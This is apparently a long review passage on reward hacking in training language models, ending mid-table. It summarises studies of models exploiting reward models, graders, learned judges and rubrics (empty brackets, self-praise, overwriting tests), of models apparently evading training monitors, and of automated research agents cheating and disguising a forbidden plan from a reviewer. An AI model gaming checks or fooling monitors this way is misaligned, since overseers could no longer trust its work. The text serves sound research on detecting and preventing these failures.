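A shortcut adds more reward when a model nearly always fails a task honestly than when it can solve it. This fits the concentration of shortcuts on the harder train tasks. Gupta and Joshi report the same tendency when models can tamper with the checker itself, with hacking emerging most readily when honest answers rarely earned a reward. But difficulty isn't sufficient, since GPT-4o and OLMo-3 32B failed almost all of the hardest train tasks and still took no shortcuts.

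More computing time can produce both more right answers and more shortcuts, as it did for GPT-5 mini on the hardest train tasks when its reasoning effort increased from low to high.

A prompt that asks for exploits can make a rare behaviour common from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. EleutherAI considered this too unlike normal training to answer its question, but it does show that the models learned slowly partly because they seldom tried exploits they could already carry out. Such a prompt is not always necessary. Nobody told the OLMo model in the train experiment to list names, though that is a much more obvious move than tampering with test inputs.

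Training examples can have the same effect as a prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Both were Qwen models, a family that had seemed resistant in EleutherAI's runs, so a model's family alone doesn't predict whether it will hack. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

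## Experiments in which the checker is corrected as well

When a model exploits a gap in a reward model or a test suite, developers can correct the checker and train again. Two-sided refinement does this repeatedly, which puts a second loop around the first:

1. Optimise a design or a model against the current checker.
2. Look for exploits, meaning outputs that pass because of a gap in the checker.
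3. Label the exploits as wrong.
4. Retrain or patch the checker so that it rejects them.
5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected checker.

The programmer who wanted a sorting routine followed these steps by hand, and each new condition in the specification was a patch.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model to predict human feedback. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Bai and colleagues were the first to repeat the whole process, in 2022. Their reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers because its training data contained too few of them, so they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers and trained again.

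### When the outer loop ends, and with what

The outer loop is itself a counterexample loop. The whole inner search acts as its proposer, and whoever labels the exploits acts as its checker. The termination proof therefore carries over. Suppose there are finitely many designs, the original checker wrongly accepts G of them, and the inner search always returns an accepted design if there is one. Suppose also that:

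- The labeller examines every design that the inner search returns and judges it correctly.
- After each correction, the checker rejects the design labelled wrong, and it keeps rejecting it in later rounds.
- Corrections never make the checker accept a new bad design or reject a good one.

Each round then either returns a good design or removes at least one gap. After at most G corrections, the loop returns a good design or correctly reports that none exists.

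The loop converges to a design the labeller accepts, which is what the designer wants only if the labeller's judgement is right. If the labeller mistakes an exploit for a good design, the loop stops there and reports success.

The proof also covers only the design that the loop returns, so the checker may still have gaps that the search never reached. These gaps matter for a language model, which keeps producing new outputs for new prompts, but not for a sorting routine, which is finished once somebody has found it. To make the checker itself reliable, somebody has to find the exploits that later searches would find.

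A correction is possible only if the evidence available to the checker distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. Let o(y) be that evidence for an output y. If a good output y and a bad output y′ produce the same evidence, so that o(y) = o(y′), every possible checker either accepts both, which leaves a gap, or rejects both, which is over-restrictive. Jackson's lift had this problem because its equipment could not detect which passenger had pressed which button.

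Reward models don't quite meet the proof's assumptions. They score an unlimited number of possible answers, and retraining can change any of the scores, so correcting one error may introduce another. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether repeated correction helps.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studies repeated correction with a gold model. The language model has 410 million parameters, the proxies have 70 or 160 million, and the gold model has 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current language model writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picks the better one. The researchers train a new proxy on these choices and then optimise the language model against it for 6,000 reinforcement learning steps. They repeat most settings eight times with different random seeds.

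The first round produced ordinary overoptimisation, and the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large divergences, as long as the language model restarted from its original state in every round.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Proxies trained on a sample of 1,000 comparisons from all rounds did slightly better than those trained on only the latest 1,000, but not as well as those trained on the full pool. Since the sample also included earlier rounds, the main advantage of pooling was probably the larger amount of data. A proxy trained on only the latest comparisons did better in round four than the first proxy had with the same number, so fresh data helped too.

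Combining the proxies themselves was less effective. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the proxies so far was little better than using the latest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round.

Restarting the language model also mattered. When the researchers continued training the model from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the proxy had improved. The model's answers had become less varied, which gave it little to learn from during reinforcement learning. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest model gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting avoids this problem but discards whatever useful behaviour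 the model had learned.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every combination of settings. Average scores understate the remaining overoptimisation. Even in the later rounds, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again as the language model moved far from its initial state.

The researchers also explain why the process may not settle quickly. A reward model is stable if optimising against it and then retraining it on the resulting answers leaves it unchanged. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable model under three conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, C scored 0.64 and A scored 0.62, so lowering C's score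 by 0.03 changes the highest-scoring output from C to A.

Stability wouldn't guarantee a correct reward model either. If the labeller consistently prefers some bad kind of answer, retraining will reproduce the error.

The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the gold model both supplied them and measured the result. Real training has no such source of labels. People who can't see what is wrong with an answer may prefer it, and the next reward model will learn to reward it. The gains therefore show what repeated correction can achieve when every label is correct.

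### Attacking a reward model on purpose

Ordinary training may take a long time to find an exploit, so a developer can instead train a second model to find exploits. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 searching for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but did not build a system to do this. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues built one that does not use annotators, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025).

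Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to judge whether the first has made a mistake. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the other one. An attacking language model earns

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

for an answer y to a prompt x, provided that R₁ exceeds the average score of ordinary answers to that prompt. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 from the first model and −2 from the second earns 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 earns −7. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the first model rates above average and the second considers terrible.

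Bukharin and colleagues kept attacks on which two reward models disagreed unusually strongly and automatically labeled them as worse than a good ordinary answer. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. They stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked.

They also attacked three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the attacking answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, with about 50 examples per model. Labels based on disagreement are thus mostly right for extreme cases but nearly useless for ordinary answers. In a test with a gold model, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 for attacks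 but only −0.05 for ordinary answers.

Training with the corrected reward models kept improving on the initial language model for two to three times as many steps as ordinary training. In the experiment with a gold model, however, the best score reached during training rose only slightly, so the correction mainly reduced the harm from training too long. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. Two rounds took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

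When the attack stops working, the kinds of exploits it can find are probably gone, but others may remain. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that fool every reward model it uses. The attacker's reward steers it away from such answers, as the answer that scored 3 and 1 shows. If both models overrate long answers, for example, the attacker isn't rewarded for producing a long bad answer, and the loop can end without correcting that error. The exploits it did find seem to have been mostly specific to one model. Attacks on one of the leading reward models transferred weakly, and attacks on the other two did not transfer between those two at all.

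### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Developers can also leave the faulty checker in place and add a monitor, a second checker that looks for exploits during training. A 2025 experiment compared several monitors on Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained with reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. The training environment had a deliberate loophole that let a program replace the function that tested it. The prompt included the function's name but didn't describe the loophole.

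Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a monitor, it discovered this loophole, usually within 80 to 100 steps. Afterwards, about 79% of its answers passed only because it had replaced the tests.

The researchers used each monitor in two ways and ran each setup three times. A penalty subtracted the full reward for a correct solution from the reward for every flagged answer. Screening removed flagged answers from the training data.

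With a monitor that was always right, penalties reduced the exploit rate to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some exploitation survived screening because the model sometimes replaced the tests and also solved the problem. The monitor accepted these answers because they were correct, so they continued to reinforce the exploit. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

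Next, they flipped 10% of this monitor's verdicts. One of the three runs with penalties then learned the exploit. The rewards explain why it could. Correct code earned 3 points and proper formatting 0.5. The penalty was also 3 points, so an exploit earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. If the monitor misses a fraction m of exploits, their average reward is

0.5(1 − m) + 3.5m = 0.5 + 3m.

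With m = 0.1, this is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. Exploiting the loophole was therefore the better strategy on problems that the model couldn't solve. A penalty above about 3.3 points would have removed the advantage, though it would have needed to be somewhat larger if the monitor also penalised honest failures by mistake. Larger penalties also make false alarms discourage good code more strongly.

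A monitor's overall accuracy did not predict how well it worked. One monitor, a probe, was a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet none of the runs with its penalty learned the exploit. Another monitor, the learned judge Claude Haiku 4.5, was right about 50% of the time. Its penalty gave some protection because it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, but its many false alarms made the model a worse programmer. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, two of three runs learned the exploit. If a monitor screens out most of the honest answers, the few exploits it misses make up a large share of what remains.

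Some models may also have learned to exploit the monitors. In runs where the model learned the exploit, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run with the judge, the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In a run with the probe, the model's programs gained more superfluous comments and misleading explanations, according to a language model's summary. The researchers had too few such runs to establish that these changes were a response to the monitors. That explanation is plausible, though, because a reward combined with a fixed monitor is another fixed checker with its own gaps. To close them, somebody would have to find and label the new exploits and then correct the monitor too.

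### Hacker, fixer and solver

Language models can now carry out every step of this repair for the programs that grade coding agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often these graders, which they call verifiers, fail. Three frontier models attacked 1,968 tasks without seeing the verifiers' code and found ways to pass 323 (16%) without solving them. Many of these tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so repairing one would have left the others exploitable.

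The researchers then built a loop with three roles, each played by a language model or, in one experiment, partly by a reference solution:

- The hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task.
- The fixer changes the verifier to block a successful attack.
- The solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop discards the fixer's change if the solver fails.

The loop stops when three attacks in the same round fail, or when it reaches a round limit. Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as hacker and fixer and tested the result against stronger models. To compensate, they let the hacker read the verifier's code, which the later attackers could not do. They also let fixers share patches between tasks, because the same weaknesses recurred.

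The first test used KernelBench, where an agent writes a program for a graphics processor and earns a reward for making it faster than a reference program. Stronger models made 133 "hinted" attacks, based on published descriptions of exploits, and 49 attacks without hints. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack counts as successful if the verifier reports at least a twelvefold speedup.

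| Verifier | Hinted attacks that succeed | Unhinted attacks that succeed | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop produced it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 13, as the loop produced it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

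The loop's final verifier blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution. The experiment used a fixed reference solution as the solver. This solution didn't use the standard method of loading custom graphics code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that method. The researchers then showed a fixer that honest solutions were failing and had it relax the defences responsible. Afterwards, the verifier accepted 98% of honest solutions and still blocked all the attacks.

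Applying the same relaxation to the earlier rounds exposed the relapse in round 5. The defences that stopped most attacks in that round were apparently also the ones that rejected honest work. By round 8, the loop had produced more precise defences that worked without the earlier ones. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore uninformative unless somebody also measures how many good solutions the checker accepts.

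Sharing patches helped but also caused trouble. The final verifier for the task in the table contained code written for 13 other tasks. In round 11, a fixer found that one shared defence blocked honest solutions and narrowed it. Acceptance of Gemini's honest solutions then rose to 94%. In the next two rounds, the loop copied the broader version back from other tasks and undid the improvement. This violates the condition that a correction must last.

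The hacker giving up did not reliably show that the verifier was safe. When the hacker couldn't see the verifier's code and fixers didn't share patches, the loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds, although 52% of hinted attacks and 20% of unhinted ones still succeeded. Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as they did with no defence. When the hacker could see the code and fixers shared patches, the hacker was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, long after the verifier had begun to block all the test attacks. One of these exploits slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up the hacker's own. None of 49 attacks by the stronger model without access to the code did this.

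The KernelBench results have limits. The researchers collected the attacks once and ran the same ones against every version of the verifier, so the attackers could not adapt to the new defences. Even for attacks of this kind, 0 successes out of 49 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

A second test covered 77 varied tasks from Terminal Bench, with a language model as the solver from the start. Unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 39% of the time before the loop and 17% afterwards. The success rate of hinted attacks, which were based on weaknesses that people had identified, fell less, from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. If half of a model's attempts were unhinted attacks and half were honest, attacks would make up about 34% of accepted attempts before the loop and still about 20% afterwards.

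Honest attempts failed more often because a patch only had to accept one of the solver's solutions, so it could reject other valid ones. One task was to repair a faulty logistic regression program. To stop agents from faking success, the fixer required the program's internal calculations to match those of a reference version. This also ruled out legitimate repairs that used a slightly different formula.

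For some tasks, no patch to the verifier could have worked. One task was to destroy a file by overwriting it several times, so that nobody could recover its contents. In the isolated test environment, the verifier could detect only that the file was gone, so any verifier that accepted a proper solution would also accept ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different test environment that records the evidence the verifier lacks.

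### Automated researchers and what their tests held out

Developers could also have AI agents find ways to correct the trained model. The checker is then a set of benchmarks for a bad behaviour, and the agents search for training methods that improve the scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

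For each failure, the agents optimised a combined score on three to five benchmarks, or on separate parts of one. The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

These precautions were necessary because optimising a single benchmark produced little or no improvement on related ones. When a team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data that a model reads) optimised one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the distance on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Three teams that each optimised a single benchmark of harmful requests also made almost no average progress on the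 benchmarks they hadn't optimised. Many of the methods that did best on the optimised benchmark did so by making the model refuse more often. In one case, the model agreed to only 6% of harmless requests.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark completely hidden from the agents. The top method on the optimised benchmarks improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than fit the visible benchmarks. How strong it is depends on what the hidden benchmarks contain:

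- Each one tests the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, in different situations. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, so a method that reduced the first could leave the second unchanged.
- Some are different parts of a benchmark that the agents also optimised, such as another set of text-based games.
- For later tests, the researchers chose among the leading methods by their scores on the hidden benchmark, which therefore no longer gave an independent estimate for the chosen method.

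The later tests included conversations produced by Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents situations and a judge model evaluates the responses. Nobody used these conversations to select the methods, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so an error in its judgement could affect all the results.

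In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri as the checker and its scores as the target. The corrected model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% score is not an independent test, because the agent was optimising for Petri's scores.

Higher scores on the visible benchmarks didn't always mean safer behaviour in the audits. For deception, the researchers audited four methods from different points in the ranking. On a scale where 10 is worst, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. This could mean that optimising for the benchmarks further could not improve safety, that such small models could not become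 much safer, or that progress continued too slowly to detect with four methods.

The check on general abilities also had a gap. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but the check accepted these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that reviewed it. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

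*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research that is harder to check could contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook, even if no agent cheats. Everyone involved may then wrongly conclude that a model is safe. The equivalent in the outer loop is a labeller approving an exploit. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing failures that existing benchmarks measure. They acknowledge that agents would have nothing to optimise against if nobody had yet learned to measure a failure.

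## Whether judges that understand the request are harder to exploit

Labelling exploits correctly requires knowing what the designer wants, and a language model may know enough to do it. A current model will reject an empty list as a sorted version of [2, 1], even if nobody has told it that sorting keeps every element. A learned judge could therefore close gaps that a written specification leaves open. Its value as a checker depends on three questions:

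- Does the judge know what the designer means?
- Does it still apply that knowledge to answers that a search has selected for their high scores?
- If developers use other judges to look for its errors, do those judges make the same errors?

### What a learned judge adds

Mathematics offers a simple test of whether a judge recognises right answers that a rule misses, because the right answer is known. If the reference answer is "3 hours", a checker that follows fixed rules may reject "180 minutes". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match by rule.

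The researchers then had a small language model reconsider every answer that the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this combined checker averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 after training with the rules alone. In general science, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers, the advantage was 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* likewise finds that a strong learned judge matters most when answers are hard to verify by rule.

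A judge can also grade medical advice or an essay, for which nobody could write complete rules. It can reject an answer that follows the wording of a request but misses its point, and a designer can ask it what a vague request probably meant. It doesn't have to be able to write a good answer itself. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett finds it persuasive that evaluation is usually easier than generation, and considers this one reason to expect alignment to be easy.

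### Barnett and Yudkowsky on human values

In 2023, Matthew Barnett made a broader argument about what models understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and throwing her out of it would grant the wish.

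Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution to this problem. He says it generally did what people meant and, when asked, could judge whether an outcome was good nearly as reliably as an average person. He concludes that developers could soon use such a model as an explicit function for telling good outcomes from bad ones, which is what a checker is supposed to be, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

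Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In a note added to his essay, he explains that the complexity of human values matters because developers would have to get an AI to *want* what people value. An AI can predict those values accurately without sharing them.

Barnett largely accepted one commenter's summary. If good values are a small and complicated target, training will not hit them by chance, but if a model knows them, the target can be specified with a short instruction to ask the model what is good. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone lacks the context of a decision, whereas a language model built into the system could have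 all of it and advise on every step.

Much of this dispute concerns what the trained AI wants. A judge's verdicts can be right without the judge wanting anything, but they have to stay right when another model is optimised against them. Vojta Kovarik raised this point in the same discussion. He thinks current models care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks without extra filters. A jailbreak is an input chosen because it gets a model to break its own rules, and training against a judge can amount to an automatic search for such inputs. Barnett's examples come from ordinary questions, so they are evidence that a judge knows the intent, but little evidence of how well it copes with this kind of search.

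### Judges that accept a bracket

An answer passes Huang and colleagues' combined checker if either the rules or the judge accepts it. Adding the judge therefore lets through some correct answers that the rules reject. It can also let through wrong answers, and it can't block wrong answers that the rules already accept.

The researchers trained their small judge further on labelled verdicts, which made it more accurate, and then used it to train the 7-billion-parameter model. For about 450 steps, the reward stayed close to the reference scores from GPT-4o. Then the reward rose sharply, and the reference score eventually collapsed. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. Even the best version from before the collapse averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, less than the model trained with the original judge.

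Anyone who understands the task can see that "{" is not the answer to a mathematics problem. An ordinary accuracy test misses a judge's mistake of accepting it, because ordinary answers are rarely just a bracket. Huang and colleagues therefore attacked several judges directly, using 471 problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The researchers measured both on answers that the rules had rejected.

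| Judge | Precision | Recall | Empty symbols accepted | Misleading opening phrases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original small judge | 68% | 49% | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| Same judge after further training | 73% | 62% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict resistance to attack. The judge general-verifier recognised more right answers than xVerify-3B with the same precision, yet misleading phrases fooled it about a hundred times as often. xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, while the other three judges write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer this reasoning. When they trained a model against xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout training.

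The model in training also didn't exploit the original small judge, although that judge accepted almost a quarter of the empty symbols. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to find the fault. A training run without exploitation is therefore limited evidence of how the judge would fare against a stronger model.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines "master keys", nearly empty answers that judges wrongly accept. Its retrained judges, the Master-RMs, resisted them. The largest was 95.15% and 86.80% accurate on two public benchmarks, better than GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet. The paper concludes that developers can safely use these judges in training. But resistance to a known list of attacks doesn't show whether a training run would find others, and high accuracy did not protect the judge that Huang and colleagues had retrained.

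*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't, using a gold-standard judge to evaluate the models trained with each on open-ended tasks. Reasoning judges produced better models, provided that the judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning and reasoned at sufficient length. With enough training, however, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned adversarial patterns that fooled the much stronger judges gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a model doesn't have to be as capable as a judge to fool it. Such patterns make the improvement from reasoning judges harder to interpret, because a model can score well by fooling the evaluating judge.

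### Judge errors and rubric omissions

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. An answer can get a high reward it doesn't deserve because the judge marks criteria as met when they aren't, or because the criteria leave out something important.

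Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. In each run, a single judge provided the reward, either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the answers but did not affect training. When the panel used the same rubric as the training judge, disagreements between them revealed possible judge errors. When the panel compared answers without the rubric, its verdicts could reveal what the rubric had left out.

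The researchers measured the training judge's errors every 25 steps. They took the criteria it had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
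| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini is good evidence of exploitation. It was about as large, roughly 25 percentage points, when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions. The same decline appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gains.

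The steady rates under GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. If a judge makes random errors, counting only new credits will pick out many of them, because a deserved credit tends to persist from one check to the next and a mistaken one often doesn't. The panel may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80. By this measure, the panel was no more reliable than the stronger training judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

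The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose when the criterion also required a side effect. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. In 29.4%, the answer was only on the right topic or used a related but different concept. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges.

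The judges had explicit instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. A judge that credited a half-met criterion therefore failed to apply the specification, and the error did not come from a missing clause in the rubric.

### What a correct verdict on a rubric can miss

The panel's verdicts differed greatly with and without the rubric. It preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

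The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults such as false claims. During training, the answers met more of the criteria for content (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). The answers also became 2.8 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and they did not test whether adding criteria against false or irrelevant material would fix the problem.

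The rubrics came from an automated collection, so better rubrics might have omitted less. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench were also unbalanced, though less so, with about 76% of the weight on things to include.

Quality still fell less with a stronger judge. When the panel judged without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But the panel preferred the original model in all four runs.

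These results support part of the case for learned judges. Without the rubric, the same models correctly judged the longer answers to be worse. The "rubric-free" instructions helped, because they asked about conciseness and relevance and told the judges to mark down a long list with several errors in it. They are a short general specification that supplies some of what the rubrics lacked, and the size of the reversal may depend on their wording.

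The study also didn't use the panel's overall opinion as the reward. It shows that judges could recognise faults in answers optimised for something else, which is easier than recognising faults in answers optimised to please those judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to detect judge errors without consulting another judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. If o is such an answer, x the prompt and C the rubric, the measure is the average of

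log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C),

divided by the length of the answer. It approaches zero as the model learns to write as though it had the rubric in front of it. In each of the four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop. It can't reveal what the rubric omits, however, because it treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal.

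### Planting a known bias in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a model begins to exploit one. A team led from Tsinghua University therefore added a bias of its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the reward as

biased score = clean score + 0.5 · b.

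The clean score came from an ordinary judge with a rubric. A second judge set b to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The feature was a particular set of words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. The model did not learn to use blessings in instruction following or the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced them there to begin with.

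Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often the feature initially appeared in successful answers. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For self-praise, this ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 on the two sets of tasks, so the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Exploitation began only after step 450. For blessings in health answers, the ratio was 1.02. Ordinary training initially reinforces a feature that accompanies successful answers, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. The pattern held for smaller and larger bonuses, although it is based on only six successful runs.

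This suggests that a model may exploit a judge's subtler biases first. For example, a bias toward answers that look thorough would initially reward both good and bad work, and the model would keep encountering that bias.

Exploitation also damaged the models' abilities. Training on instruction following with the clean score raised the model's result on a benchmark of that skill from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. For health questions, the clean score raised the result from 42.8 to 47.4, and the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

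The researchers chose the biases themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common or strong such biases are in real judges. The bonus was also large, given that they counted any clean score above 0.5 as success. The clean judge's knowledge offered no protection once they added the bonus to its score.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of exploitation. It sees prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and searches for the step where the change began. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six cases. Self-praise in one answer may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when nearly all answers contain it. The comparison included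 only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

Developers often use several judges in the hope that one will notice what another misses. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. A common formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

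Three studies from 2026 estimated this number on labelling and evaluation tasks:

| Study | Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
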